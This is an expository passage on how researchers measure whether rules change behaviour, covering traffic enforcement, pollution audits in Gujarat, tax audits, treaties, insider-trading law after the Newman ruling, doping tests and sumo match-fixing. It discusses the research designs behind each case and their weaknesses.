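DeAngelo and Hansen got similar results whether they chose their comparison areas by geography or by a data-driven method. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The State of Oregon's *The Effect of Police Enforcement on Roadway Safety*, whose figures seem to come from an earlier draft of the research, reports that average speeds went up and that highway deaths rose 5–6% relative to the rest of the United States and 12–14% relative to neighbouring Washington and Idaho. These comparisons are valid only if nothing else made Oregon's roads more dangerous than other states'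 at the same time. If budget cuts also reduced road maintenance or ambulance services, for example, the estimated effect of the troopers would be too large.

The speed limits did not change, so the layoffs, like the arrest of the Danish police, show only how much enforcement adds to a rule's effect.

Smuggling rarely has an outcome as easy to observe as a road death, and most of what is known about it comes from law enforcement. This makes it easy to mistake better concealment for compliance. If smugglers respond to higher penalties by setting up more convincing shell companies, inspectors will catch fewer of them and recorded compliance will rise, even if smugglers send as many illegal shipments as before.

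### When a rule ends

The end of a rule provides a second test. If the rule changed behaviour, ending it should reverse the change, as seems to have happened when five Wrexham sites returned to 30mph. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, studied traffic cameras that voters had switched off in a referendum. The cameras were meant to prevent collisions between vehicles on crossing roads by stopping drivers from running red lights, but they also encouraged drivers to stop when it would have been safer to carry on, which risked a different kind of accident. Using 12 years of police data with the location of each accident, the researchers found that the cameras had changed the mix of accidents but found no evidence of a fall in total accidents or injuries, so a count of red-light violations could have made the programme look like a success.

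This design assumes that people return to their old behaviour once the rule has gone. Drivers may keep a habit, and a company that has rewritten its software for domestic chips may not switch back when a ban ends. The change after the repeal would then be smaller than the rule's original effect. People who expect a repeal may also put off purchases until then, which makes the rule look more restrictive in its last months than it was. Courts can reverse rules too, as voters and governments can. The Newman ruling of 2014 narrowed US insider-trading law, and courts later reversed part of that change.

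### Choosing at random

If chance decides who comes under a rule, the people under it and the people not under it should be alike on average, including in ways that nobody can measure. Researchers then don't have to assume that two places would have changed in the same way without the rule. They still need the treatment of one group not to affect the other, and a measure of behaviour that the people under study cannot falsify.

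Duflo and colleagues took this approach in Gujarat with 473 factories in two industrial regions. Roughly half kept hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to check 20% of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

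At the factories that chose their own auditors, the engineers found that 56% of pollution readings were within the legal limits. The auditors falsely reported another 29% as within the limits. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked for both groups of factories at once reported more pollution at the ones in the reformed scheme, so the reform did not work only by attracting honest auditors.

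As a result, recorded compliance fell: auditors in the reformed scheme were 15 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits. A regulator who saw only their reports might have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse. But when researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories in the reformed scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary.

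That average depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for them. Many were still over the limit after cutting, so the compliance rate didn't reflect most of the improvement, as with Boston's speed limit.

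Even here, the two groups may have influenced each other. Tentative evidence suggests that auditors became more accurate at the ordinary factories after a surprise check there. If so, the experiment understates how much the reform improved reporting. Because auditors arranged their visits in advance, factories could also have run their cleaning equipment just for those visits, so the later survey is better evidence about pollution than the audit reports. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they could not use the random assignment to separate the effect of the surprise checks from that of the central fund. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered too.

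Tax authorities can choose at random whom to audit and whom to threaten with an audit, which lets them measure how many people cheat and how many the threat deters. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed such an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

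The audits showed that people hid almost none of the income that employers, banks and others report to the tax office, but a substantial share of the income that only they reported. The audits and the letters both led people to declare more of this self-reported income and had no effect on the rest. Since most income is reported by others, an average across all income would make the threat look weak, even though it worked on the income where people had room to cheat.

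Even thorough audits of randomly selected people miss some income, such as undeclared cash. An audit may also teach cheats what auditors overlook, so someone who declares more the next year may also be hiding other income better. The people who received letters already knew they might be audited, so their responses show the effect of a more credible threat, not what Danes would pay if there were no audits.

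### Rules that people choose to accept

States choose whether to join a treaty rather than being assigned at random. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, comparing the two groups afterwards is weak evidence of whether the drug works.

Her own example is Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that sign it promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and other current transactions. In her data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of years and non-signatories in 76%. An earlier study by Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between countries and estimated that signing made them up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

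But among the countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF generally urged countries to sign after they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein therefore corrected statistically for unmeasured traits, such as a government's commitment to open markets, that might make a country more likely both to sign and to keep its promise. This lowered the estimated effect to about 13 points, and she concluded that the treaty had little power of its own.

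Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that intend to comply and still hold them to their promise when circumstances change. They also argued that a government that removes restrictions so that it can sign is already responding to the treaty. On that view, the treaty caused part of the change before signing, and leaving that part out underestimates the treaty's effect.

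Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objection is stronger. They ran von Stein's model for countries in the second year after their last restriction and got an estimate of 12.9 points with the correction for unmeasured traits and 16.4 without it. Most of the gap between 13 and 27 therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country last imposed restrictions. They then compared signatories with non-signatories that had similar measured characteristics, and got a figure close to the original 27. That makes the result less dependent on a particular model, but it does not account for unmeasured traits.

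The treaty probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain. On either side's estimates, the raw 50-point gap between signatories and other countries greatly overstates that effect. The same problem arises with voluntary industry codes of conduct, because the companies that sign may be the ones that already behave as the code requires.

### When no comparison is clean

When every available comparison has a serious flaw, researchers can still work out the largest and smallest effects consistent with the evidence, which they call *bounding* the effect.

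Take the country whose recorded imports fell from 1,000 chips to 900, and suppose that its neighbour's records are too unreliable to use directly. Investigators think that smugglers brought in somewhere between 0 and 300 more chips, so buyers received between 900 and 1,200. Without the ban, buyers might have purchased as few as 1,000, if demand had stayed flat, or as many as 1,600, if it had grown by the 60% recorded next door. Then:

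largest reduction = highest counterfactual − lowest actual figure = 1,600 − 900 = 700

smallest reduction = lowest counterfactual − highest actual figure = 1,000 − 1,200 = −200

The ban could have cut imports by up to 700 chips or, in principle, raised them by up to 200, so we can't yet tell whether it reduced imports at all. More evidence can narrow this range. If smuggled chips sell for well above the normal price, and buyers aren't hoarding because they expect a tighter ban, they would presumably have wanted at least as many chips at the normal price, so the smallest reduction is zero. If inspections also rule out more than 100 smuggled chips, and imports grew by at least 20% in every similar country without a ban, then buyers received at most 1,000 chips and would otherwise have bought at least 1,200. The ban would then have cut imports by between 200 and 700 chips.

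These bounds do not require any single comparison to be exactly right, but they depend on the limits researchers choose. If demand could have fallen without the ban, for example because of a recession, 1,000 is too high a lower limit for the counterfactual. Choosing narrow limits just to get a precise answer hides the uncertainty.

A related check is to ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. If smugglers brought in at most 100 chips, the ban had an effect unless buyers would have bought 1,000 or fewer without it. That would mean their demand stayed flat or fell while demand in every similar country grew by at least a fifth. People who know the market can judge how likely that is without relying on a statistical model.

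## Does insider-trading law change how insiders trade?

The effects of most changes to insider-trading law are hard to measure. Modern US laws on the subject are mostly federal and cover every company at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Lawmakers also tend to act after a spate of insider trading, so a later fall in such trading may only be a return to normal. *Do Shareholder Lawsuits Deter Insider Trading?* describes both problems.

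A court ruling in December 2014 largely avoided these problems. It came as a surprise, it loosened the law in only three states, and other courts undid much of it about two years later. This makes it a good natural experiment, meaning an event outside the control of those affected that changes a rule for some people and not for others.

### The Newman ruling

The statute US prosecutors rely on does not mention insider trading. Courts treat insider trading as a kind of fraud, in which someone betrays a duty to keep information secret. An insider who passes on secret information is a *tipper*, and an outsider who trades on it is a *tippee*. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, the tipper commits fraud only if he gains personally from the tip, and the tippee is liable only if he knows, or should know, that the tipper broke a duty.

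*United States v. Newman* (2014) concerned two hedge fund managers, Todd Newman and Anthony Chiasson. The Second Circuit decided it, and its rulings bind federal courts in Connecticut, Vermont and New York, which includes Wall Street. An employee of the computer maker Dell gave unpublished earnings figures to an analyst at an investment firm, who passed them to an analyst at Newman's fund. The second analyst told Newman and an analyst at Chiasson's fund, who told Chiasson. Figures from the chipmaker Nvidia reached both men through a similar chain. Newman's fund made about $4 million from the trades, and Chiasson's made about $68 million. A jury convicted both men, and the judge sentenced Newman to 54 months in prison and Chiasson to 78.

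The appeals court threw out the convictions. It held that prosecutors must prove a tippee knew the insider had received a personal benefit, which is difficult when the tippee is three or four steps away from the insider. The ruling also made the benefit harder to prove. According to Restrepo's *The impact of insider trading doctrine on the incidence of insider trading*, prosecutors could no longer infer a benefit just because the tipper and tippee were friends. They had to show a "meaningfully close personal relationship" and an exchange that offered the tipper at least a potential gain of money or something similarly valuable.

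In 2016 the Supreme Court held in *Salman v. United States* that giving information to a friend or relative who trades on it is enough of a benefit. In 2017 the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Martoma* that *Salman*'s reasoning had eliminated the "meaningfully close" test, but it later revised that opinion and kept a looser version of the test. Neither case removed the requirement that the tippee know about the benefit, so the law did not return exactly to its earlier state.

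Like Wales's lower speed limit, the ruling changed which acts were violations, so the number of violations could have fallen even as people traded more on secret information. Researchers therefore have to measure the trading itself, whether or not it was still illegal.

### Share prices before mergers

A company that wants to buy another usually has to offer well above the market price. Anyone who hears of the plan early can profit by buying shares in the target, and their trades push up the price. Suppose the target's shares rise from $100 to $106 in the weeks before the announcement, when the overall market's movement would have taken them to $102. The unexplained rise of about 4% is called the *run-up*.

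In *Does Insider Trading Law Change Behavior?* (2019), the legal scholar Menesh Patel (not the Patel who worked with Putniņš) compared run-ups before and after the *Newman* ruling. The average run-up was more than three times as high after the ruling. The increase was largest immediately after the ruling and then faded, which Patel attributes to later court decisions on tippees.

Run-ups also have innocent causes, such as newspaper reports of a rumoured deal or professional investors guessing which companies will attract a bid. Patel controlled for rumours in the news, and the difference remained. But the study compares one period with another, so something else that made mergers easier to predict in 2015 could also have raised run-ups. This is less likely because the effect faded, so the other cause would have had to come and go at about the same time as the legal change.

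The tripling is also less dramatic than it sounds, because run-ups had become so small that a rise of a few percentage points was enough to triple them. Dutordoir, Vagenas-Nanos and colleagues found in *A rundown of merger target run-ups*, a study of 2,816 US deals, that the median run-up over the 20 trading days before the announcement fell from 9.0% in 1985–1989 to 2.2% in 2010–2018.

The long decline is evidence about the law, which became stricter in four steps over the period. Dutordoir and colleagues compared deals in the 180 days before each of the first three changes with deals shortly afterwards. The median run-up fell from 11.6% to 8.4%, from 5.8% to 4.5%, and from 3.7% to 1.5%. It did not fall in Canada when the US rules changed, and it fell most in deals with many advisers, where more people know about the deal in advance. However, about a third of the total decline over the three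 changes happened in the years between them. Stricter enforcement may explain some of that. *The Deterrent Effect of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Enforcement Intensity* (Del Guercio, Odders-White and Ready, 2017) found smaller run-ups when the SEC had more resources. But a gradual change in how investors learn about deals would also produce a decline between the rule changes.

Restrepo studied a 1997 Supreme Court ruling that widened the law. The Court upheld the case against James O'Hagan, a lawyer whose firm was advising a company that wanted to buy Pillsbury. O'Hagan had bought Pillsbury shares and options without telling the firm or its client. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the Court held that secretly trading on information from his firm and its client was fraud. The decision covered every US company, so Restrepo had no unaffected group. Instead, he compared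 run-ups, the price rises before takeover announcements, with the price jumps on the day of the announcements. Before the decision, run-ups were 7 percentage points lower than announcement-day returns, and after it they were 9 points lower.

That two-point change probably overstates the fall in run-ups. If less information leaks beforehand, more of the price rise is left for announcement day, so a shift of one point from the run-up to the announcement would widen the gap by two. Dutordoir and colleagues found that run-ups shrank over the decades while announcement returns grew, and the total hardly changed. Restrepo's result supports the idea that the wider law deterred some trading, but the effect could be about half as large as it appears.

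### Hedge funds and their local companies

Pierce's *Capital-Market Effects of Tipper-Tippee Insider Trading Law* had a better comparison because the *Newman* ruling bound courts in only three states. Large investment managers in the United States must report their shareholdings every quarter, and Pierce used these reports to see whether hedge funds bought shares before good earnings announcements and sold them before bad ones.

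After the ruling, hedge funds in the three states became sharply better at this, but only when they traded shares in companies based in those states. Their performance fell back when the courts reversed the ruling. Pierce found no improvement among funds elsewhere. Local investors often know local companies better for legitimate reasons, but they had that advantage before December 2014 and would not have lost it two years later. A general improvement in the funds' research would also have improved their other trades.

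The quarterly reports omit shares that a fund buys and sells between two reporting dates, so Pierce may have overlooked some of the quickest trading on tips. But some of the improvement may have come from analysts questioning company employees more boldly without learning any secrets. That would be an effect of the ruling, but not an increase in trading on inside information.

Other investors seem to have noticed. In 2015 and 2016, daily trading volume in the three states' companies fell by 8.9% to 9.8% relative to companies elsewhere, and the number of trades fell by 10.4% to 11.8%. Hedge funds based outside the three states cut their trading in those companies by about 12%. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices widened by 2.6% to 3.3%, as one would expect if dealers were protecting themselves against better-informed customers.

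The volume figures may be too large. Investors who gave up on a New York company may have bought shares in a Californian one instead, which would raise trading in the comparison group. But the error is probably small, because there are far more companies outside the three states and the displaced trading would be spread thinly among them.

Insider trading can also bring information into prices sooner. Pierce (2020), in *Insider Trading Enforcement and the Private Information Environment*, found signs that share prices in the three states adjusted faster after the ruling. Some economists see this as an argument against the law, but it is also further evidence that the law had been limiting insider trading.

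### The trades of people who were caught

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2024), in *Legal risk and insider trading*, studied illegal trades directly, using data on 530 SEC investigations that covered more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies between 1995 and 2018. Share prices moved by 49% on average between when an insider learned of a merger and when it was announced. The median trader made about $95,000 and paid a penalty of $160,000.

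Their model predicts that insiders who face greater legal risk trade in smaller amounts and start earlier, because heavy buying just before an announcement attracts attention. They tested this with the *Newman* ruling, which reduced legal risk most for people who got their information through social connections and least for those who got it directly. Among people trading on second-hand information, the dollar volume of informed trading rose by 30.8% of a standard deviation, and trades came later. If volumes typically differ from the average by around $1 million, that is an increase of about $308,000.

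Kacperczyk and Pagnotta then looked at a period when the risk went up. Preet Bharara became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan in 2009 and became known for pursuing insider traders. During his tenure, a normalised measure of insiders' share of trading fell by 66.9% in his district. Insiders there also acted on more valuable tips than insiders elsewhere, which suggests that they had stopped trading on less valuable ones. They seemed to trade earlier too, but that result was not statistically significant.

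Bharara's office won more than 70 insider-trading convictions between 2009 and 2014, according to PYMNTS's *Navigating Choppy Waters Post-Patel*, and convictions slowed after *Newman*. Convictions were therefore common while insiders were trading cautiously and became rarer when tippees were trading more.

The 530 investigations cover only people the authorities caught, who may not be typical. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this makes their estimates a lower bound on the effect of legal risk, because the most responsive insiders tend to drop out of the data. Suppose ten insiders each buy 150,000 shares, and the regulator investigates anyone who buys more than 100,000. When the penalty rises, five cut their purchases to 50,000 shares and five to 120,000. The average purchase falls by 65,000 shares, to 85,000. But the regulator now catches only the five who bought 120,000, so the fall in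 the data is only 30,000. People who ignore legal risk are also more likely to trade conspicuously and get caught, so they are overrepresented in the data.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta also looked separately at cases that stock exchanges, brokers and industry regulators had referred to the SEC, probably because of unusual trading. These insiders were likely among the least careful, but they too responded to changes in legal risk.

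The argument for a lower bound accounts for insiders' choices but not prosecutors'. After *Newman*, the SEC may have dropped its smaller tipping cases and kept the biggest, which would raise the average volume in the data even if no insider traded more. An aggressive prosecutor may also take on smaller cases, which would lower the average. Either change could make the estimates too high. This is a serious weakness in the study on its own, but it does not affect run-ups or hedge funds' holdings, which don't depend on whom the authorities pursue. All three measures moved in the same direction after the ruling, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because their flaws are so different.

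### Laws that nobody enforces

*Newman* weakened a law that the authorities were enforcing vigorously. Many other countries have had strict laws that they did not enforce. Bhattacharya and Daouk's *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it.

"The World Price of Insider Trading" measured the effect through the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares. Investors who expect to lose money to insiders should demand a higher return. The cost of equity did not change after a country passed a law against insider trading, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution.

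Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) later argued in *When No Law is Better than a Good Law* that an unenforced law can be worse than none. Their reasoning applies when an act harms others but also protects the person who does it, as with carrying a gun in a lawless town. The invented scores below show how well two people fare when one always obeys the law and the other obeys it only out of self-interest.

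| | Law-abiding person | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| No law, so both carry guns | 4 | 4 |
| Enforced law, so neither does | 6 | 6 |
| Unenforced law, so only one does | 0 | 7 |

An unenforced law can leave the people who obey it worse off than no law at all, because it restrains only them. Something similar can happen in a stock market. Without an insider-trading law, many insiders trade on vague information and compete away most of one another's profits, so it isn't worthwhile for them to find out more. An unenforced law stops only the honest insiders from trading. The rest face less competition, which can make it profitable to get precise information, and ordinary investors then lose more than they would with no law. The argument doesn't apply to laws against acts such as pollution, because polluting doesn't protect the polluter from other people's pollution.

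The data partly fit this theory. In emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country passed an insider-trading law but did not enforce it. Developed countries showed no such effect. The earlier result that passing a law changes nothing seems to have been an average over countries where it did harm and countries where it did not.

Countries don't choose at random when to pass a law or start prosecuting, which makes this evidence weaker than the evidence from *Newman*. A government that brings its first case may also be reforming its courts or opening its market to foreigners. Of the 38 countries that had prosecuted anyone, 29 did so for the first time in 1990 or later, when many markets were changing in other ways. Bhattacharya and Daouk controlled for market liberalisation, the ease of trading and currency risk. In the later paper they also allowed for the possibility that changes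 in the cost of equity had led to the laws. They found that this was a real problem, but that the result held after they corrected for it. Such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check, and no set of controls can cover every reform that might accompany a first prosecution.

The cost of equity is also an indirect measure of what insiders do, and other multi-country studies disagree about the effects of enforcement. Bhattacharya and Daouk cite a study by Bris, which found that enforcement made insider trading more common and more profitable, while harsher laws deterred it. La Porta and colleagues found that public enforcement of securities law does little to help markets, while disclosure rules and private lawsuits do help. Durnev and Nain found that where controlling shareholders can exploit a company, restrictions on insider trading lead to less transparent accounts, perhaps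 because those shareholders find other ways to take the company's money. A count of insider trades would miss such displacement.

The finding that a first prosecution lowers the cost of equity is plausible and fits the US evidence that enforcement matters. The claim that an unenforced law does harm is less certain, because it rests on one set of countries and depends on the law stopping enough honest insiders from trading.

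### Common and deterred

Insider trading remains common in the United States, even though authorities there enforce the law more than most. Patel and Putniņš roughly estimated that it occurs before one in five mergers. PYMNTS's *US study finds mergers riddled with insider trading* describes research that found suspicious trading in options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) around more than a quarter of mergers between 1996 and 2012.

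The law could still deter a lot of insider trading, because these figures count only the people it fails to stop. When the *Newman* ruling reduced the risk of prison for tippees for a time, some who had held back started trading, and others traded more. This was only part of the trading that the law deters, because the ruling left the ban on insiders trading for themselves in place, and tippees had to consider that a higher court might reverse it. Abolishing the whole law would presumably lead to much more insider trading, but a two-year change to one part of it can't show how much more.

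## Do doping tests and match-fixing rules change what athletes do?

Sports bodies record race results and, in some sports, athletes' blood values, whether or not they suspect anyone of doping. When testing becomes stricter, researchers can look for changes in these records without relying on positive tests or confessions. Race times are especially useful because racers dope to go faster.

### What the passport measures

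Endurance athletes dope mainly to get more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. They can inject erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce red cells, or have a blood transfusion. A transfusion of the athlete's own stored blood puts nothing foreign into the body, and as of 2020 laboratories had no valid direct test for it.

The *Athlete Biological Passport* looks for the effects of doping instead of the drug. Cycling introduced it in 2008, and athletics followed over the next three years. Its main markers are haemoglobin, the protein that carries the oxygen, and the percentage of red cells that are newly made, which doctors call reticulocytes. EPO raises the reticulocyte percentage while an athlete is taking it. After the athlete stops, or after a transfusion, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones. Haemoglobin is then high and reticulocytes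 are low, which rarely happens naturally. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* gives the formula that combines the two:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with 150 grams of haemoglobin and 1% reticulocytes scores 90. If a transfusion raised the haemoglobin to 165 grams and cut the reticulocytes to 0.36%, the score would rise to 129.

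The software starts from the normal range for the population and adjusts it to the athlete's own values as more samples come in. It flags any value that a clean, healthy athlete would have at most a 1% chance of producing. Anti-doping bodies collect more than 30,000 samples a year, so this limit would flag about 300 of them on each marker even if nobody doped. Experts therefore review the flagged profiles.

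*Biological passport parameters* (Zorzoli, 2011) describes the first three years of the biological passport in cycling. Zorzoli worked for the UCI, the sport's governing body. Officials created more than 1,000 profiles but had opened only nine cases based on them by the end of 2010. Testers also used the profiles to decide whom to target, and more than 20 riders in the programme tested positive for EPO or similar drugs.

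### Cyclists and their blood

The UCI began testing blood in 1997 and barred men from a race if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood, which limited how much EPO riders took but didn't stop them from doping. Saugy and Leuenberger (2020) write in *Antidoping* that EPO could raise a rider's level from a natural 44% to more than 55%. Teams bought the same kind of analyser as the UCI's testers, so they could check their riders' levels themselves. According to Canadian Cycling Magazine, dopers treated the limit as permission to take EPO until they reached 50%, and riders with naturally low levels gained the most.

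In 2001 the UCI adopted a urine test for EPO. By 2003, low or very low reticulocyte percentages had become typical, which suggested that riders had switched to transfusions combined with EPO doses too small for the test to catch easily. Zorzoli found that samples with extreme reticulocyte percentages (below 0.4% or above 2%) made up about 10% of the total every year from 2001 to 2007, although high values became rarer and low ones more common. The urine test changed riders' doping methods, but there is no sign in these figures that it changed the number of riders who doped.

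Under the passport, by contrast, the share of extreme samples fell to 2–3% after 2008, and there were no values below 0.2% or above 2.4% from 2009 on. Zorzoli points out that the newer samples included some taken outside competition, when riders are more likely to be taking drugs, so the choice of testing dates is unlikely to explain the fall.

But the passport monitors reticulocytes, so riders who kept doping had a strong incentive to keep their levels looking normal. The Gujarat auditors' reports had a similar flaw as a measure of pollution. The blood data are strong evidence that the heaviest doping stopped, but much weaker evidence that riders gave up doping altogether.

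### Smaller doses

Marty, Nicholson and Haas (2015), an independent commission on doping in cycling, said in their *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* that they had heard credible accounts that the biological passport and other reforms since 2006 had changed elite riders' behaviour considerably. Their biggest worry, as quoted in beSpacific's *Cycling Independent Reform Commission Report to the President*, was that dopers had moved to tiny, carefully controlled doses that kept their blood values steady. Testers did not visit between 11pm and 6am, so a rider could take a small dose late in the evening and test clean by morning.

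The commission's interviewees generally thought that doping had either become less common or now brought smaller gains. Channel 4 reported the commission's conclusion that riders could "at least be competitive when riding clean".

Stricter testing can have an effect even if nobody stops doping, by reducing how much dopers gain. Suppose 20 riders in a field of 100 dope and each becomes 3% faster. Stricter testing then forces all 20 to cut their doses, and they gain only 1%. 20% of the riders still dope, but a clean rider who is naturally 2% faster than a doper used to lose to him and now wins. A survey that recorded only whether athletes had doped would show no change.

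It is unclear how much athletes gain from small doses, because there are few studies and their results conflict. Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, conclude that the passport makes testing more sensitive to small doses but can't replace tests that identify a particular drug.

### Two world championships

World Athletics, the governing body of track and field, took blood from every athlete at its 2011 championships in Daegu, South Korea, and its 2013 championships in Moscow. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, used the 3,683 samples to estimate how common blood doping was. They combined seven blood measurements into one score per athlete. They then simulated the scores that endurance athletes would have if none of them doped, and if all of them took low doses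 of EPO. They estimated the prevalence from where the real scores fell between these two extremes. For example, if clean athletes averaged 0 and dopers averaged 1, a group average of 0.18 would mean that 18% of the group doped.

For athletes who ran or walked 800 metres or more, the estimate was 18% in 2011, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 22%. In 2013 it was 15%, with an interval of 12% to 19%. The difference is well within the uncertainty. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true change somewhere between a fall of eight percentage points and a rise of two, so the passport might have removed two-fifths of the blood doping or none of it. (The survey estimate of 43.6% for the same 2011 championships covered every kind of doping in every event, so it isn't directly comparable.)

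The comparison would be a weak test of the passport even with more athletes. Officials had been building blood profiles since 2009 and had announced in advance that they would test everyone in Daegu, so it was not really a "before" measurement. Scores were also lower across the board in Moscow, where a different laboratory did the analysis. Faiss and colleagues treated that as a measurement error and corrected for it. This was reasonable, but if doping had fallen among athletes of all kinds, the correction would have hidden some of the fall.

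The method also can't distinguish fewer dopers from smaller doses. In the simulation, the average score is the same whether 18% of athletes take the dose or 36% take one that shifts their blood values half as far.

In one country, which Faiss and colleagues do not name, the estimated prevalence of doping fell from 74% of 27 endurance athletes to 9% of 31 between the two championships. That drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the 18 countries they compared, but the blood samples don't show whether it came from the passport, another kind of enforcement or a different team.

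### Slower races

If the passport made doping less rewarding, athletes from heavily doped teams should have become slower. In *Association Between Implementation of the Athlete Biological Passport and Female Elite Runners' Performance*, Iljukov, Kauppi and colleagues (2020) compared the eight fastest women each year in five events at the Russian championships between 2008–2012 and 2013–2017. They divided the years there because the first passport bans came around 2011 and a later inquiry found that the people around Russian dopers did not understand the system until spring 2012.

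| Event | Average slowdown | Slowdown in % | Runners meeting the international standard, 2008–2012 | Runners meeting it, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800m | 2.3 seconds | 2.0% | 21 | 13 |
| 1,500m | 5.3 seconds | 2.2% | 19 | 11 |
| 3,000m steeplechase | 2.3 seconds | 0.4% | 10 | 9 |
| 5,000m | 31.6 seconds | 3.4% | 13 | 7 |
| 10,000m | 49.8 seconds | 2.6% | 12 | 10 |

The slowdown was statistically significant in every event except the steeplechase, which also depends on jumping skill and which Russia had not traditionally cultivated. It was about the same size as the 1% to 4% gains that earlier research found when elite runners had transfusions. Gains that large require more than 800 millilitres of blood or substantial doses of EPO, which the passport reliably detects.

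Bans explain part of the change. Of the 75 runners who met the international standard in the first period, 40 later received a doping ban, compared with 15 of the 50 in the second. The number who never received one was 35 in both periods, so the whole fall was among runners who were eventually caught. When a ban removes a fast runner, a slower one takes her place in the top eight, so the passport can worsen the average time without deterring anyone still racing. Some banned runners came back after 2012, but none matched her earlier best, perhaps because they were running clean or because they were older.

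The study's biggest weakness is its lack of a comparison group. Russia may have had a less talented generation of runners. The shoe-review site RunRepeat found that the best Russian performances had been getting worse since 2004 in 76% of 42 athletics disciplines, so some of the decline may have started before the passport. A blanket ban also kept Russian athletes out of the 2016 Olympics, which gave them less reason to reach their peak. Times from another country's championships would have helped separate these causes from the passport's effect.

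Better shoes would have hidden some of the slowdown. *Effect of Advanced Shoe Technology on the Evolution of Road Race Times* found that elite times over 10km, the half-marathon and the marathon were fairly steady from 2012 to 2016, then improved as runners adopted a new type of shoe. This hardly affects the Russian data, which come from the track and end in 2017, but it is a serious problem for studies that run into the 2020s.

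Dragcevic, Jaksic and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of doping, anti-doping measures, and sociological factors*, counted how many of the roughly 250 to 300 best performances of all time fell in each year from 1968 to 2023, for the men's and women's 100m, 800m and 5,000m. After adjusting for a general upward trend and other factors, they found about 88% fewer top performances in the women's 800m in the years with the blood passport, with a very wide interval of 39% to 98%. Their abstract also reports an effect in the men's 800m, but their detailed results show none for that or any other event. Blood doping ought to help most in the 5,000m, where they found no effect, so this is poor evidence that the passport affected the best performances worldwide.

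Even the women's 800m result is doubtful. Athletics rules limited testosterone levels in that event from 2011 to 2015 and again from 2019, so the limits overlap with the passport for much of the period. The database also leaves out performances already linked to doping. If the passport exposed more dopers, the count for recent years would fall even if nobody had raced differently.

Testing outside competitions, an older change that spread from 1990, appears to have had a larger effect, but that effect is just as hard to isolate. Dragcevic and colleagues found that its spread coincided with far fewer top performances in the women's 100m and 800m. *Sex differences in elite track and field performances* reports that women's world records in the events it studied did not improve after 1990. But East Germany's state doping programme ended at about the same time, so testing may explain only part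 of these results.

Race times can also help testers decide which athletes to test further. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* (Iljukov, Bermon and Schumacher, 2018) describes a runner whose earlier races predicted a marathon time of 2 hours 23 minutes 35 seconds. He finished about six minutes faster, a difference of 4.2%, while an elite runner's results normally vary by 1.0% to 1.4%. Testers took extra blood samples, which showed signs of doping, and he admitted to doping.

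### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

Match-fixing also leaves traces in results. A top-division sumo wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. If he wins at least eight, he is sure to rise in the rankings, which determine his pay and status; otherwise he falls. A wrestler with seven wins after 14 bouts therefore has much more at stake on the last day than an opponent who already has eight, so the opponent has little to lose by selling him the match.

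Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, studied 32,000 sumo bouts between 1989 and 2000 and found that wrestlers who needed one more win won more often than their records predicted. Such an excess can be used to estimate how many bouts were fixed. In a hypothetical set of 100 bouts between two evenly matched groups, each group should win about 50. If the group that needs the win takes 70, and fixed bouts always go its way, then about 40 bouts were fixed and the groups split the other 60 evenly.

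Two findings suggest that the excess wins came from rigging rather than from wrestlers trying harder when more was at stake. When the same two men next met, the earlier winner lost more often than expected, as if returning a favor, which extra effort would not explain. The excess wins also disappeared when media scrutiny of match-rigging was high. A wrestler on seven wins needs the eighth just as badly at those times, so if effort had caused the pattern, it should have continued.

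This is good evidence that scrutiny reduced fixing rather than just hiding it, because the study measured the results of bouts, not the number of people caught. However, the method looks for fixing where the incentive is strongest, so it would miss wrestlers who moved their deals to earlier, less suspicious bouts. The periods of scrutiny were also short, and the rigging returned when they ended. Fixing in the top divisions declined in the years after the study, and after a scandal over wrestlers' text messages it became too rare to detect statistically. Junior wrestlers, who gain little from rigging a bout, showed no sign of it in any period.

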